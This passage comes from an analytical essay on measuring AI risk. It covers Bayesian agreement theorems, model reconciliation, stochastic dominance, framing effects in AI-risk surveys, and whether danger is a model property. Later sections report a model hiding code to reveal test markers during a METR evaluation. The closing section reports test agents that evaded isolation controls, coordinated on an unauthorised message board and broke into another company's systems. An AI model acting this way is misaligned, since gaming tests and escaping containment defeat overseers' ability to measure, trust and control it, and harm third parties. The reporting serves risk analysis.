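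It would be reasonable to ask the sceptic not to rule out an entry on the firm's list unless he can show that spread is physically impossible, but Nielsen and Stewart argue that absolute continuity is not a general requirement of rationality. When the outcomes form a continuum, such as every exact moment at which a server might fail, nobody can give all of them a positive probability. There is also no single prior with respect to which all others are absolutely continuous.

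They also point out that merging happens "almost surely", which means with probability 1 according to the person who expects it, so she can be certain that she and a colleague will agree and still be wrong. And a government can't use a theorem about an endless stream of data to work out how long it will have to wait. Nielsen and Stewart find that if absolute continuity is replaced with a weaker condition, a rational person must be certain only that she and her colleague will eventually either agree or polarise.

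Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem concerns two Bayesians who share a prior but have seen different evidence. According to *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022), they must have the same estimate once their estimates are common knowledge, even if they never show each other their data. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows hers, and so on.

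For example, two engineers share the uniform prior, and each knows how many deployments the other has examined. One has seen 1 leak in 98 deployments and says 2%. The other has seen 4 leaks in 48 different deployments and says 10%. From these numbers, each can work out how many leaks the other saw. Together they have 5 leaks in 146 deployments, so both should now say 6/148, or 4.1%.

If the second engineer had started from Beta(1, 19), and both knew it, they could have pooled their data in the same way, but one would have ended at 4.1% and the other at 3.6%. The common prior is therefore essential, and assuming one removes the disagreement that Jaynes's principle failed to resolve. Aumann showed that people can't knowingly disagree just because they have seen different things, but he assumed that they had the same starting point.

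### Letting the data judge two models

Roth and colleagues try to get agreement without priors. They consider two parties whose rival models each assign a probability to every individual case. Nobody can check such a probability directly, because a person such as Alice either dies within the next year or doesn't, but we can compare a model's average prediction for a large group with what happened to that group. Roth and colleagues show that when two models disagree widely, we can use the disagreement to find a group on which the data can refute at least one of them.

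Suppose two models predict leaks in 10,000 deployments, and the parties decide that a difference of more than 5 percentage points counts as a disagreement. The procedure, which its inventors call Reconcile, would go like this:

1. Find the cases on which the models disagree. There are 2,000 of them, all using one vendor's agents. Model 1 gives each a 10% chance of a leak and model 2 gives each 2%.
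2. Separate the cases where model 1 is higher from those where model 2 is higher. Here model 1 is higher in all of them.
3. Count what happened. There were 160 leaks, or 8%. The predictions are 8 points apart, so whatever the count had been, at least one model would have been wrong by 4 points or more. Model 2 is the worse of the two, at 6 points too low.
4. Raise model 2's predictions for the whole group by 6 points.
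5. Look for disagreements again, and repeat until they affect less than a chosen share of cases.

The correction also makes model 2 more accurate. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where a leak counts as 1 and no leak as 0. A correction lowers the score by the group's share of all cases times the square of the correction, which here is 0.2 × 0.06² = 0.00072. Each round lowers one model's score by at least a fixed amount, and no score can fall below zero, so the process has to end. If B₁ and B₂ are the initial scores, ε is the difference that counts as a disagreement, and α is the share of cases at which the parties stop, then

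number of rounds ≤ 16(B₁ + B₂) / (αε²)

This works whether the parties treat probabilities as frequencies, chances or credences, and whether or not the world is deterministic. Other researchers had often found equally accurate models with conflicting predictions. Roth and colleagues explain that those models had to belong to a fixed family, such as decision trees of limited depth, whereas a corrected model can fall outside the family it came from.

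*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to run the procedure on real data. Behzad and colleagues used five datasets common in fairness research, including one on German credit, and built pairs of models with similar accuracy but different predictions. The procedure converged quickly, and the models in each pair became almost identical. They also reconciled larger collections of models one after another. A single accurate model was enough to make the final one accurate, even when others were poor. If only one model predicted well for a sizeable minority group, the final model kept that accuracy, which averaging the models would not guarantee. This kind of agreement is more valuable than a majority vote because a single model can prevail when the data support it.

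However, two models can agree and still be wrong. In the example, the procedure stops with model 1 at 10% and model 2 at 8% because they are within 5 points, although model 1 still appears too high given the data. Roth and colleagues give a more extreme example with two possible worlds. In the first, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the second, God picked half of all days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. No record of the weather could distinguish these worlds, so two forecasters who agree on 50% may both be wrong about every day.

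The guarantee covers most cases, so it doesn't ensure that the models agree in any particular one. If two models agree on 99% of people, a man named Kasey may belong to the other 1%, and the agreement about everyone else doesn't help him. Roth and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could examine the few cases like his, or that he could be given the more favourable prediction. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, accept that data can't settle single cases, but argue that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions, because data can then refute and improve models that disagree widely. An insurer that covers thousands of AI agents could therefore benefit from the procedure more than a firm deciding about one.

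The parties also have to share data, or at least agree on how to collect them, and the data must be new to both models. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 data points would give agreement within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, if the initial models have a Brier score of at most 0.1. This estimate is rough because it leaves out constant factors.

A hospital could collect that many records, but 5 percentage points is far too coarse for rare disasters. Two models that put the probability of spread at 0.001 and 0.04 would count as agreeing, although their expected losses from spread would be $0.5m and $20m. By the same formula, agreement within 0.1 percentage points on 99.9% of cases would take roughly 3 billion data points, even if the initial models had a Brier score of only 0.001. No firm is likely to have records of 3 billion deployments, and if one did,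 the total number of cases of spread would no longer be small.

### Rankings that don't need a chosen measure

Some comparisons need much less agreement. Suppose tighter access controls would halve the probabilities of a leak and of spread without affecting outages. The firm's risk curve, which gives the probability of losing at least a given amount, would then be lower for every amount.

| Loss of at least | Agent as it is | With tighter controls |
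|---|---|---|
| $1m | 0.121 | 0.1105 |
| $10m | 0.021 | 0.0105 |
| $500m | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Everyone who prefers smaller losses to larger ones must rank the tighter controls as less risky, for a reason that is easy to see. Suppose an assessor gives each loss a badness score u, with u(0) = 0 and higher scores for larger losses. Her average score is

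u($1m) × P(at least $1m)

\+ [u($10m) − u($1m)] × P(at least $10m)

\+ [u($500m) − u($10m)] × P(at least $500m)

The scores and differences are all positive, so lowering all three probabilities lowers the total, whatever scores she chose. Moving to another fixed baseline doesn't change the ranking either, because it shifts both curves sideways by the same amount. No threshold reverses the ranking, although the two options may tie at some thresholds.

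The same reasoning applies to different kinds of harm. In the fourth check, the ranking of two energy technologies depended on how much a public death counted relative to a worker's death. But if technology X killed 2 workers and 3 members of the public for each unit of electricity, and technology Y killed 0.5 workers and 2 members of the public, X would be riskier whatever weight public deaths were given, from zero upwards.

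When two curves cross, comparing them requires a further assumption about the assessor. A mean-preserving spread of a gamble moves probability from the middle of the distribution towards both ends without changing the average. The economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1970 that everyone who is averse to risk will prefer the original gamble to the spread-out version. For losses, being averse to risk means that each additional million lost hurts at least as much as the one before.

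This settles a comparison from the running example. The firm's agent and a second agent, whose only possible harm is a $1m outage with a probability of 0.8, both have an expected loss of $0.8m. Their curves cross, since the second agent is more likely to cost $1m but can't cost more. The first agent's losses are a mean-preserving spread of the second's, so every risk-averse manager should rank the first agent as riskier. (A manager who cares only about expected loss would be indifferent.)

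The disease problem has the same structure. The gamble, with a 1/3 chance of no deaths and a 2/3 chance of 600, is a mean-preserving spread of the certain loss of 400 lives, so it is the riskier programme by Rothschild and Stiglitz's definition under either wording. Yet 78% of the students who read the version worded in deaths chose it. Either those students were unreasonable, or the ranking does not hold in every reasonable frame.

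If the second agent's outage probability is 0.9 instead of 0.8, even risk-averse managers can disagree about which agent is riskier. The second agent now has an expected loss of $0.9m, so a manager who cares only about averages will call it riskier than the first. One who mainly fears losing $500m will still consider the first agent riskier. An analyst can rank such risks by choosing a badness score, but the ranking depends on the score she chooses, and Kaplan and Garrick warn that this loses a great deal of information.

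All these rankings take the probabilities as given, but people's estimates differ. Even so, some changes don't increase the risk on any estimate. Suppose the firm cuts its agent's connection to outside systems, without which spread is impossible. The engineer's probability of spread falls from 0.001 to zero, and a more worried colleague's falls from 0.1 to zero. For both of them, the new curve is lower at the top and no higher anywhere else. The sceptic's curve doesn't change, because he never thought spread was possible. All three can agree that cutting the connection doesn't increase the risk, and the engineer and the colleague can agree that it reduces the risk, even if they disagree about how much there was to begin with. This holds only if the change doesn't create new dangers. If the agent needed the connection to download security updates, cutting it might make leaks more likely, and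 the ranking would again depend on the estimates.

### Who decides which frames are reasonable?

Risk therefore has nothing as general as the interval in relativity, but several kinds of statement can hold for large groups of assessors.

| Statement about the firm's agent | Who has to accept it |
|---|---|
| It can leak data | Anyone who accepts the evidence about which files it can open |
| About 2% of deployments like this one leak | Anyone who accepts a long record as relevant and had not ruled that rate out |
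| Its expected loss is at least $0.3m | Anyone who accepts the figures for outages and leaks and expects no offsetting gains |
| Tighter controls would make it less risky | Anyone who prefers smaller losses and accepts what the controls do |
| It has a 0.001 probability of spreading | Nobody, unless they share a prior or there is a long record of similar agents |

Step 5 is too strict, since the first four statements need neither a complete list of scenarios nor an absolute reference point. But each statement holds only for people who meet its condition, and anyone can produce agreement by declaring dissenters unreasonable. Nielsen and Stewart discuss the philosopher John Earman's suggestion that decisions about what to give zero probability may help define a scientific community. If so, members of a community would satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition by definition, and their eventual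 agreement would not be evidence that outsiders were wrong.

Some frames can be excluded without relying on anyone's authority. A frame is defective if its probabilities are incoherent, if it omits evidence that its author has seen, or if shared data have refuted its predictions. Roth and colleagues turn the last of these tests into a formal procedure, which they call a contestable model. Anyone can challenge the model by naming a group of cases. If the group is large and the model's average prediction for it is clearly wrong, the model has to change. The challenger's credentials don't matter, which is an advantage over a panel of experts. But somebody still has to set the minimum group size, and a group of a dozen people will probably be too small to force a change, even if the model is badly wrong for them.

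Other exclusions are value judgements or conventions. No data can show that a death among the public should count twice as much as a worker's, or that an analyst should use the Jeffreys prior. Slovic called defining risk an exercise in power, and so is deciding whose frame is reasonable. That is a good reason to involve the people who would bear the losses, and to have assessors say which frames they excluded and why. If a regulator dismissed every estimate above 1% for spread, the remaining assessors would all agree that spread contributes no more than $5m to the firm's expected loss, but that limit would come from the regulator's decision and not from anything learned about the agent.

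Agreement can be mistaken even when nobody has engineered it. Suppose every reasonable assessor had called the Swedish builders' work with asbestos safe, given the evidence available at the time. The asbestos would have harmed the builders' lungs just as much. Agreement among reasonable frames is good evidence about how large a risk is, but a realist who defines the risk as whatever those frames agree on has to say that the asbestos was safe until someone discovered the harm.

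## How far stated AI risk moves with wording and scoring

Most published figures for the risk of an AI catastrophe come from surveys, and the answers change with how surveyors put the question. The change is a framing effect only if the surveyors altered the wording and kept the content the same. If they ask about a different event, or testers change what counts as a success, the question is different and a different answer may be right. This distinction matters to anyone who cites the changes as evidence that AI risk is only a matter of framing.

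### Three questions about extinction

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the third survey, from late 2023, each respondent got one of three questions (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they named different causes or periods.

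| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These are different questions, so some difference between the answers is reasonable. The third mean is lower than the first, as it should be, because the third question covers a shorter period. The second mean should also be lower than the first, because losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction. Instead it is higher by about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. No respondent saw more than one of the questions, so none contradicted themselves, but similar groups of researchers should give similar answers. The mention of lost control presumably made one route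 to extinction easier to imagine. The content of the questions can't justify a difference in that direction, so it looks like a framing effect.

A fourth question makes the inconsistency worse. Nearly all the respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the last category 9% on average. The same people had averaged about 17% on the three direct questions, even though "extremely bad" includes extinction and they had to assume in the fourth question that such machines will exist. Both answers could be right only if AI were more likely to destroy humanity without becoming that capable. More likely, people give each outcome less when they must divide 100% among five, which resembles the partition dependence in the second check.

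The medians make the effect of wording look larger than it is. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The median reaches 10% once half of the respondents answer 10% or more, so about one respondent in ten had to raise their answer to 10% or more for the median to double from 5% to 10%.

The same caution applies to changes over time. AI Impacts fielded its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the first question in the table rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. The first question's wording had not changed, so the rise came from researchers becoming more worried or from different researchers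 replying, not from framing. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

### When will machines do everything?

The surveys also contain a much larger gap, between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Portfolio reports that the dates in the December 2024 survey were 2042 and 2098.

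An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats differences of this kind as framing effects. Grace and colleagues say only that the gap would seem to be a framing effect if both questions refer to the same event, and they list reasons why respondents may not have read them that way. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Some may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to. The 69-year gap therefore probably reflects both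 a framing effect and a difference in what was asked, and the survey can't separate them.

A cleaner test asked about the same event in two formats. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of it happening. The other half gave the chance of it happening within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Anyone with settled beliefs would give the same forecast in both formats, so the difference is a framing effect. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

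Researchers expected the 50% point sooner in 2023 than in 2022, whichever format was used. The combined forecast in 2022 had put it 37 years away, and even the later of the two answers in 2023 was sooner than that.

These dates affect estimates of risk because many feared catastrophes require very capable machines. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe once such machines exist, that it would follow quickly, and that it can't happen without them. With the forecast for tasks, she gets a risk of at least 5% by 2100, since the machines are at least 50% likely to exist by then. With the forecast for occupations, she gets less than 5%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two questions and reporting a range instead of a single year. On an earlier set of answers, that gave a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations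 by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range shows more of the uncertainty than either median, but pooling also averages over two questions that respondents may have understood differently.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest shift on record came from changing how people wrote down their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the Institute first gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

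The first answer, 5%, is 750,000 times the second, 1 in 15 million. With eight billion people alive, 5% implies an expected loss of 400 million lives, and 1 in 15 million implies about 530. For AI alone, Grace and colleagues describe a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude, which would lower a 2% estimate to about one in tens of millions.

The event and the deadline were the same both times, and lightning is not evidence about AI, so this is a framing effect. Its cause is less clear because the Institute changed the answer format and added examples at the same time. On a percentage scale, someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest number that comes to mind. Examples with long odds may have the opposite effect and draw people towards odds of one in millions. There is no good reason to treat either answer as what the graduates really thought.

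An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought the effect was probably smaller among participants in its forecasting tournament. The employee reasoned that most of the experts had already formed views, and that the "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record, are more used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the employee also said that the Institute had not expected so large an effect in the public survey.

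Forecasts in the tournament differed between groups even though the question stayed the same. Superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.38%, and experts gave it 3%, about eight times as high. The two groups spent four months trying to persuade each other and had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's mind.

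### Comparisons between different questions

Most of the apparent contradictions between AI Impacts' figures and those of other surveys disappear once one compares the questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the first AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the 5% that researchers gave in 2023. But the organisers had added "unimpeded" in brackets, which seems to ask about AI advances that nobody holds back. They also offered ranges to choose from, and the respondents were people who wanted to attend an event on the subject. Because the wording, the answer format and the respondents all differed, the comparison can't show how much each one mattered.

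*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if the world carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and someone could easily expect a loss of $100 billion without expecting extinction. The result is therefore not directly comparable with a 10% median for extinction with no time limit, although it sounds far more alarming. When the experts assumed that people would take pragmatic measures against the risks, only five risks remained above 10%. The world is safer in that second scenario, so the drop is not a framing effect either.

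Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with a median estimate of 10% for the risk of extinction, because a person can take a risk seriously and still worry more about something else.

Surveyors can also change the question when they report the answers. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what percentage of them would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid progress" described AI better than two slower scenarios. The average answer was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the answers don't show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, since an expert who is 51% sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure. After critics pointed this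 out, the Institute reworded its report to match the question.

### One model, several scores

Tests of AI models are less vague than opinions, but their results also depend on the testers' choices. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its draft answers that revealed the tests METR would use to mark them. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

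| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The third is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results, and leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The usual warning about statistical error would not have been enough, because the first interval ends at 40 hours and another way of counting gives 71 hours.

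The three figures measure different things. A manager deciding what work to give the model needs to count cheating as failure. Someone worried about break-ins may care more that the model can get past a restriction than that it broke the rules of the test. METR's choice of method can therefore be criticized only for how well it serves a particular purpose.

The second case involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning between moves, and OpenAI's own tools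 condensed long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made a large difference with the first harness and hardly any with the second. ARC Prize says one harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the other measures how well a model performs with the tools its maker designed for it. The harnesses differ in test conditions as well as in what they measure. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

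Comparisons can mislead when people leave out which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that journalists, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness, Astra was still far ahead, but by about 55 points rather than 92.

Both tests measure capability, which is an input to a risk assessment, not the risk itself. METR considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, so a time horizon can affect its judgement, but it didn't need a precise one here. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did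 not change its conclusions. A firm using Astra would also need to know which harness its own set-up resembled.

### Does an unstable answer mean there is no risk?

The graduates' answers are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them, but unstable estimates don't show that there is nothing to estimate. If machines ever become able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, that will happen at some date, though people may argue about the definition. Researchers forecasting this put the 50% point 17 years away in one format and 34 in the other, but that gap doesn't mean there can be no such date. Either the researchers had not settled what they thought, or the survey measured it badly.

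If the 750,000-fold drop showed that AI risk is unreal, it would also show that the risk of an asteroid impact is unreal, because the drop was in the stated probability of extinction from any cause. But whether an asteroid is on a collision course does not depend on a survey's format.

By the odds form of Bayes' theorem from the fifth check, unstable answers count against a real probability of AI extinction only if they are more likely when there is no such probability than when there is one. People who have rarely thought about tiny probabilities would probably give unstable answers in both cases. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of seeing such swings at 90% if the probability is real and 95% if it isn't. Someone who was 50% confident that it is real should then drop to about 49%. The surveys don't bear on whether an event that would happen at most once can have a real probability.

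*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the first AI Impacts question. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. But the models had probably learned from much the same text, including reports of the expert surveys, so their agreement may mostly reflect those shared sources. It doesn't show that the real risk is 10%, just as the graduates' answers don't show that there is no risk.

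The tournament is better evidence for a critic of inherent risk, because wording can't easily explain the gap between the specialists and the superforecasters. Based on the fifth check, we would also expect such a gap between people with different priors and little shared data. But the gap supports only the claim that the amount of risk is in dispute, since neither group's median was zero.

Unstable answers limit what anyone can claim from a survey. Grace and colleagues accept that if unimportant changes in wording have large effects, even the combined answers may not be an accurate guide. It is therefore too strong to cite either a 10% median or 1 in 15 million as the measured risk of extinction. It is safer to cite results that held under every wording. On each of the four questions asked in 2023, more than a third of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome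 as bad as extinction. This result describes only what researchers say, and all four questions asked for percentages. Grace and colleagues think their respondents' expertise may protect them from the effect seen among the graduates, and note that those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. To test whether expertise protects them, AI Impacts would have to give some of the researchers the lightning example and ask them for "1 in X".

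## Judging three claims about AI risk

People who warn about AI in public often say that a particular model is inherently dangerous, that running an AI system adds risk, or that AI could cause human extinction. They seldom quote a survey median or a test score. The five checks lead to a different verdict on each of these three claims. The same checks apply to the opposing claim that AI risk is only a matter of framing.

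### "This model is inherently dangerous"

The best case for this claim treats danger like the fragility of the wine glass in the first check. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, because the glass would break if someone dropped it, whether or not anyone is watching. On this reading, a model is inherently dangerous if it would help someone do serious harm when they asked and nothing stopped it. Anthropic made a conditional claim of this kind when it announced a new model in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warning that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's cybersecurity skills to do serious damage.

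A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* shows why this reading is attractive. The commenter imagines a car with a metal rod that meets a safety standard, then the same car in a world without that standard. The commenter expects most people to call the car equally safe in both cases, but adds that it would still be foolish to use the rod without a standard. So how safe a thing is and how much reason anyone has to trust it are separate questions.

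Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety are meaningless unless they specify a context. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may read like an ordinary request to deal with something urgent, and the model that writes it has no information about what the link opens. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email would be to make it refuse to write any emails. The essay is mainly about misuse, and its exceptions include sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

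Banerjee and Raju (2026) reach a similar position in *CENTRY*, where they propose a method for monitoring AI systems in use. They define risk as the expected harm over a set of possible outcomes. The probabilities depend on where and how people use the system, so they conclude that risk is not an "intrinsic scalar property" of a model, meaning a single number that the model has in isolation. Yet they also divide the risk among three sources that they call intrinsic: datasets, hardware, and models or algorithms. These statements are compatible if "intrinsic" describes what the system itself contributes. But the division has the same weakness as splitting credit between two controls. If a model does harm only in combination with a certain dataset, no fact about the harm determines how much of it belongs to each. Banerjee and Raju accept this and call their division operational. They also leave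 deployment context out of the three sources as a first approximation, although their definition depends on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the dispositional reading less than it seems, because they are talking about risk, while someone who compares a model to a glass is talking about a hazard. A glass's fragility is a hazard, but the risk that it will break this year depends on who handles it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, addresses the separate question of where developers should put their safety measures. It recommends putting some in the model and others in the surrounding system. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of that, since they don't consider work on models useless.

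Anthropic's September 2026 release is almost a controlled experiment on the question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with identical weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public, but Anthropic screens its traffic. A probe monitors the model's internal activity and flags anything related to hacking, and a separate AI model then helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the flagged requests instead. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. The model showed the strongest hacking abilities of any Anthropic had released when its safeguards were off, but performed only about as well as Opus 4.8 when they were on.

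Since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, any difference in danger between them is not intrinsic to the model in Lewis's sense. They share the same disposition. Fable 5.1's safeguards are like the packing around a glass, which makes a break less likely but leaves the glass just as fragile. Anthropic considers these safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to get around.

The claim therefore passes the first check, because what the weights would do without safeguards doesn't depend on how anyone describes them. It also passes the second, because one serious harm is enough to make something dangerous, so the list of harms doesn't have to be complete. It would be harder to show that the model is not dangerous. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts that a team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons, but was not certain.

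The third check is harder for the claim to pass. Almost anything would do harm in some circumstances. Steel breaks under enough force, but people call glass fragile because it breaks under ordinary knocks. So anyone who calls a model dangerous needs some idea of which circumstances are ordinary for it, and these depend on how the developer releases it. To see how much difference the release makes, suppose one user in 10,000 wants help with a break-in.

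| Release | Users | Would-be attackers | Share that safeguards stop | Attackers who get help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General access with safeguards | 10 million | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| Vetted access without safeguards | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0% | 0.2 |
| Public weights | 10 million | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 |

All three releases use the same weights, so they have the same disposition. Vetted access produces the least misuse, even without safeguards, because so few people have it.

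Publishing the weights changes the circumstances. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes the safeguards on an earlier pair of Anthropic models as a layer separate from the weights, so a person who downloaded only the weights would not get the safeguards. The developer could no longer monitor requests for signs of misuse, an ability that Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a notable potential advantage of closed models. Refusals learned in training do come with the weights, but a user may be able to remove them with further training. The developer also can't recall copies that people have saved. The figure of 1,000 attackers is probably too high for a very large model, because many of them could not afford the computers to run it.

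None of this changes the disposition, but it makes it much more likely that somebody will provide the circumstances that trigger it. "Inherently dangerous" is then a better but still incomplete guide to the risk, because email filters and software updates can stop attacks whatever model the attacker used. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that if most defences have to be outside the model, open and closed releases might differ little in safety. That looks less convincing for cybersecurity now that Anthropic can limit a model's hacking performance to that of an older one, as long as it doesn't release the weights. But they correctly predicted that such safeguards would also block harmless requests. Anthropic says this will happen with Fable 5.1, and it loosens the safeguards only after checking who is asking, which is information the model doesn't have.

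On the fourth check, saying how dangerous something is requires a baseline. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, which is a narrower claim than saying it gives no help. Narayanan and Kapoor report an assessment that found open models add little to the existing risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but add substantially to the risk from intimate images made without consent. The finding about vulnerabilities is from 2024 or earlier and may not hold for a model as capable as Mythos 5.1.

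Under the fifth check, there is therefore little that every reasonable assessor must agree on. They should all accept that the weights can do skilled hacking work when nothing blocks the request, but they may reasonably doubt that stronger safeguards always reduce risk, because safeguards can also hinder people trying to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. The claim is true if it means that the model is capable of serious harm, which tests can show, but false if it means that the model carries a fixed amount of risk wherever it runs.

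### "Running this agent for a year adds risk"

This claim is about one agent at one firm, so most of the circumstances are already known. The first check is whether the agent can cause the losses in the firm's table. Its access to confidential files shows that a leak is possible. Spread to other firms' systems was more speculative until something very similar happened in July 2026.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed them to do this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers mostly the week from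 7 to 13 July. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The intrusion proves that AI agents can break into another company's systems without being told to. The sceptic in the fifth check gave spread a probability of zero. The sceptic can now defend that figure only by pointing to a relevant difference, such as the firm's agent having no connection to outside systems.

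The intrusion does not show how often such things happen. An analyst could get several rates from the same counts.

| Reference class | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| Agents that used the message board | 700 of about 1,200, or 58% |
| All the agents launched, if there were 20,000 | 3.5% |
| All the agents launched, if there were 90,000 | 0.8% |

None of these is the probability that the firm's agent will spread during a year of office work. The 700 agents also shared discoveries and gave one another tasks, so statistically they are closer to one event than to 700 independent trials. To estimate a yearly rate, the analyst would need to know how many comparable agents other companies ran without an intrusion, for how long, and whether anyone would have noticed one.

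The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the tests. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. METR found that many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. An agent at an ordinary firm might behave better with tasks it could complete, although firms also set impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR did not set out to confirm the report's claims, and detecting an attack does not necessarily prevent it. The intrusion also does not support the firm's estimate that spread would cost $500m.

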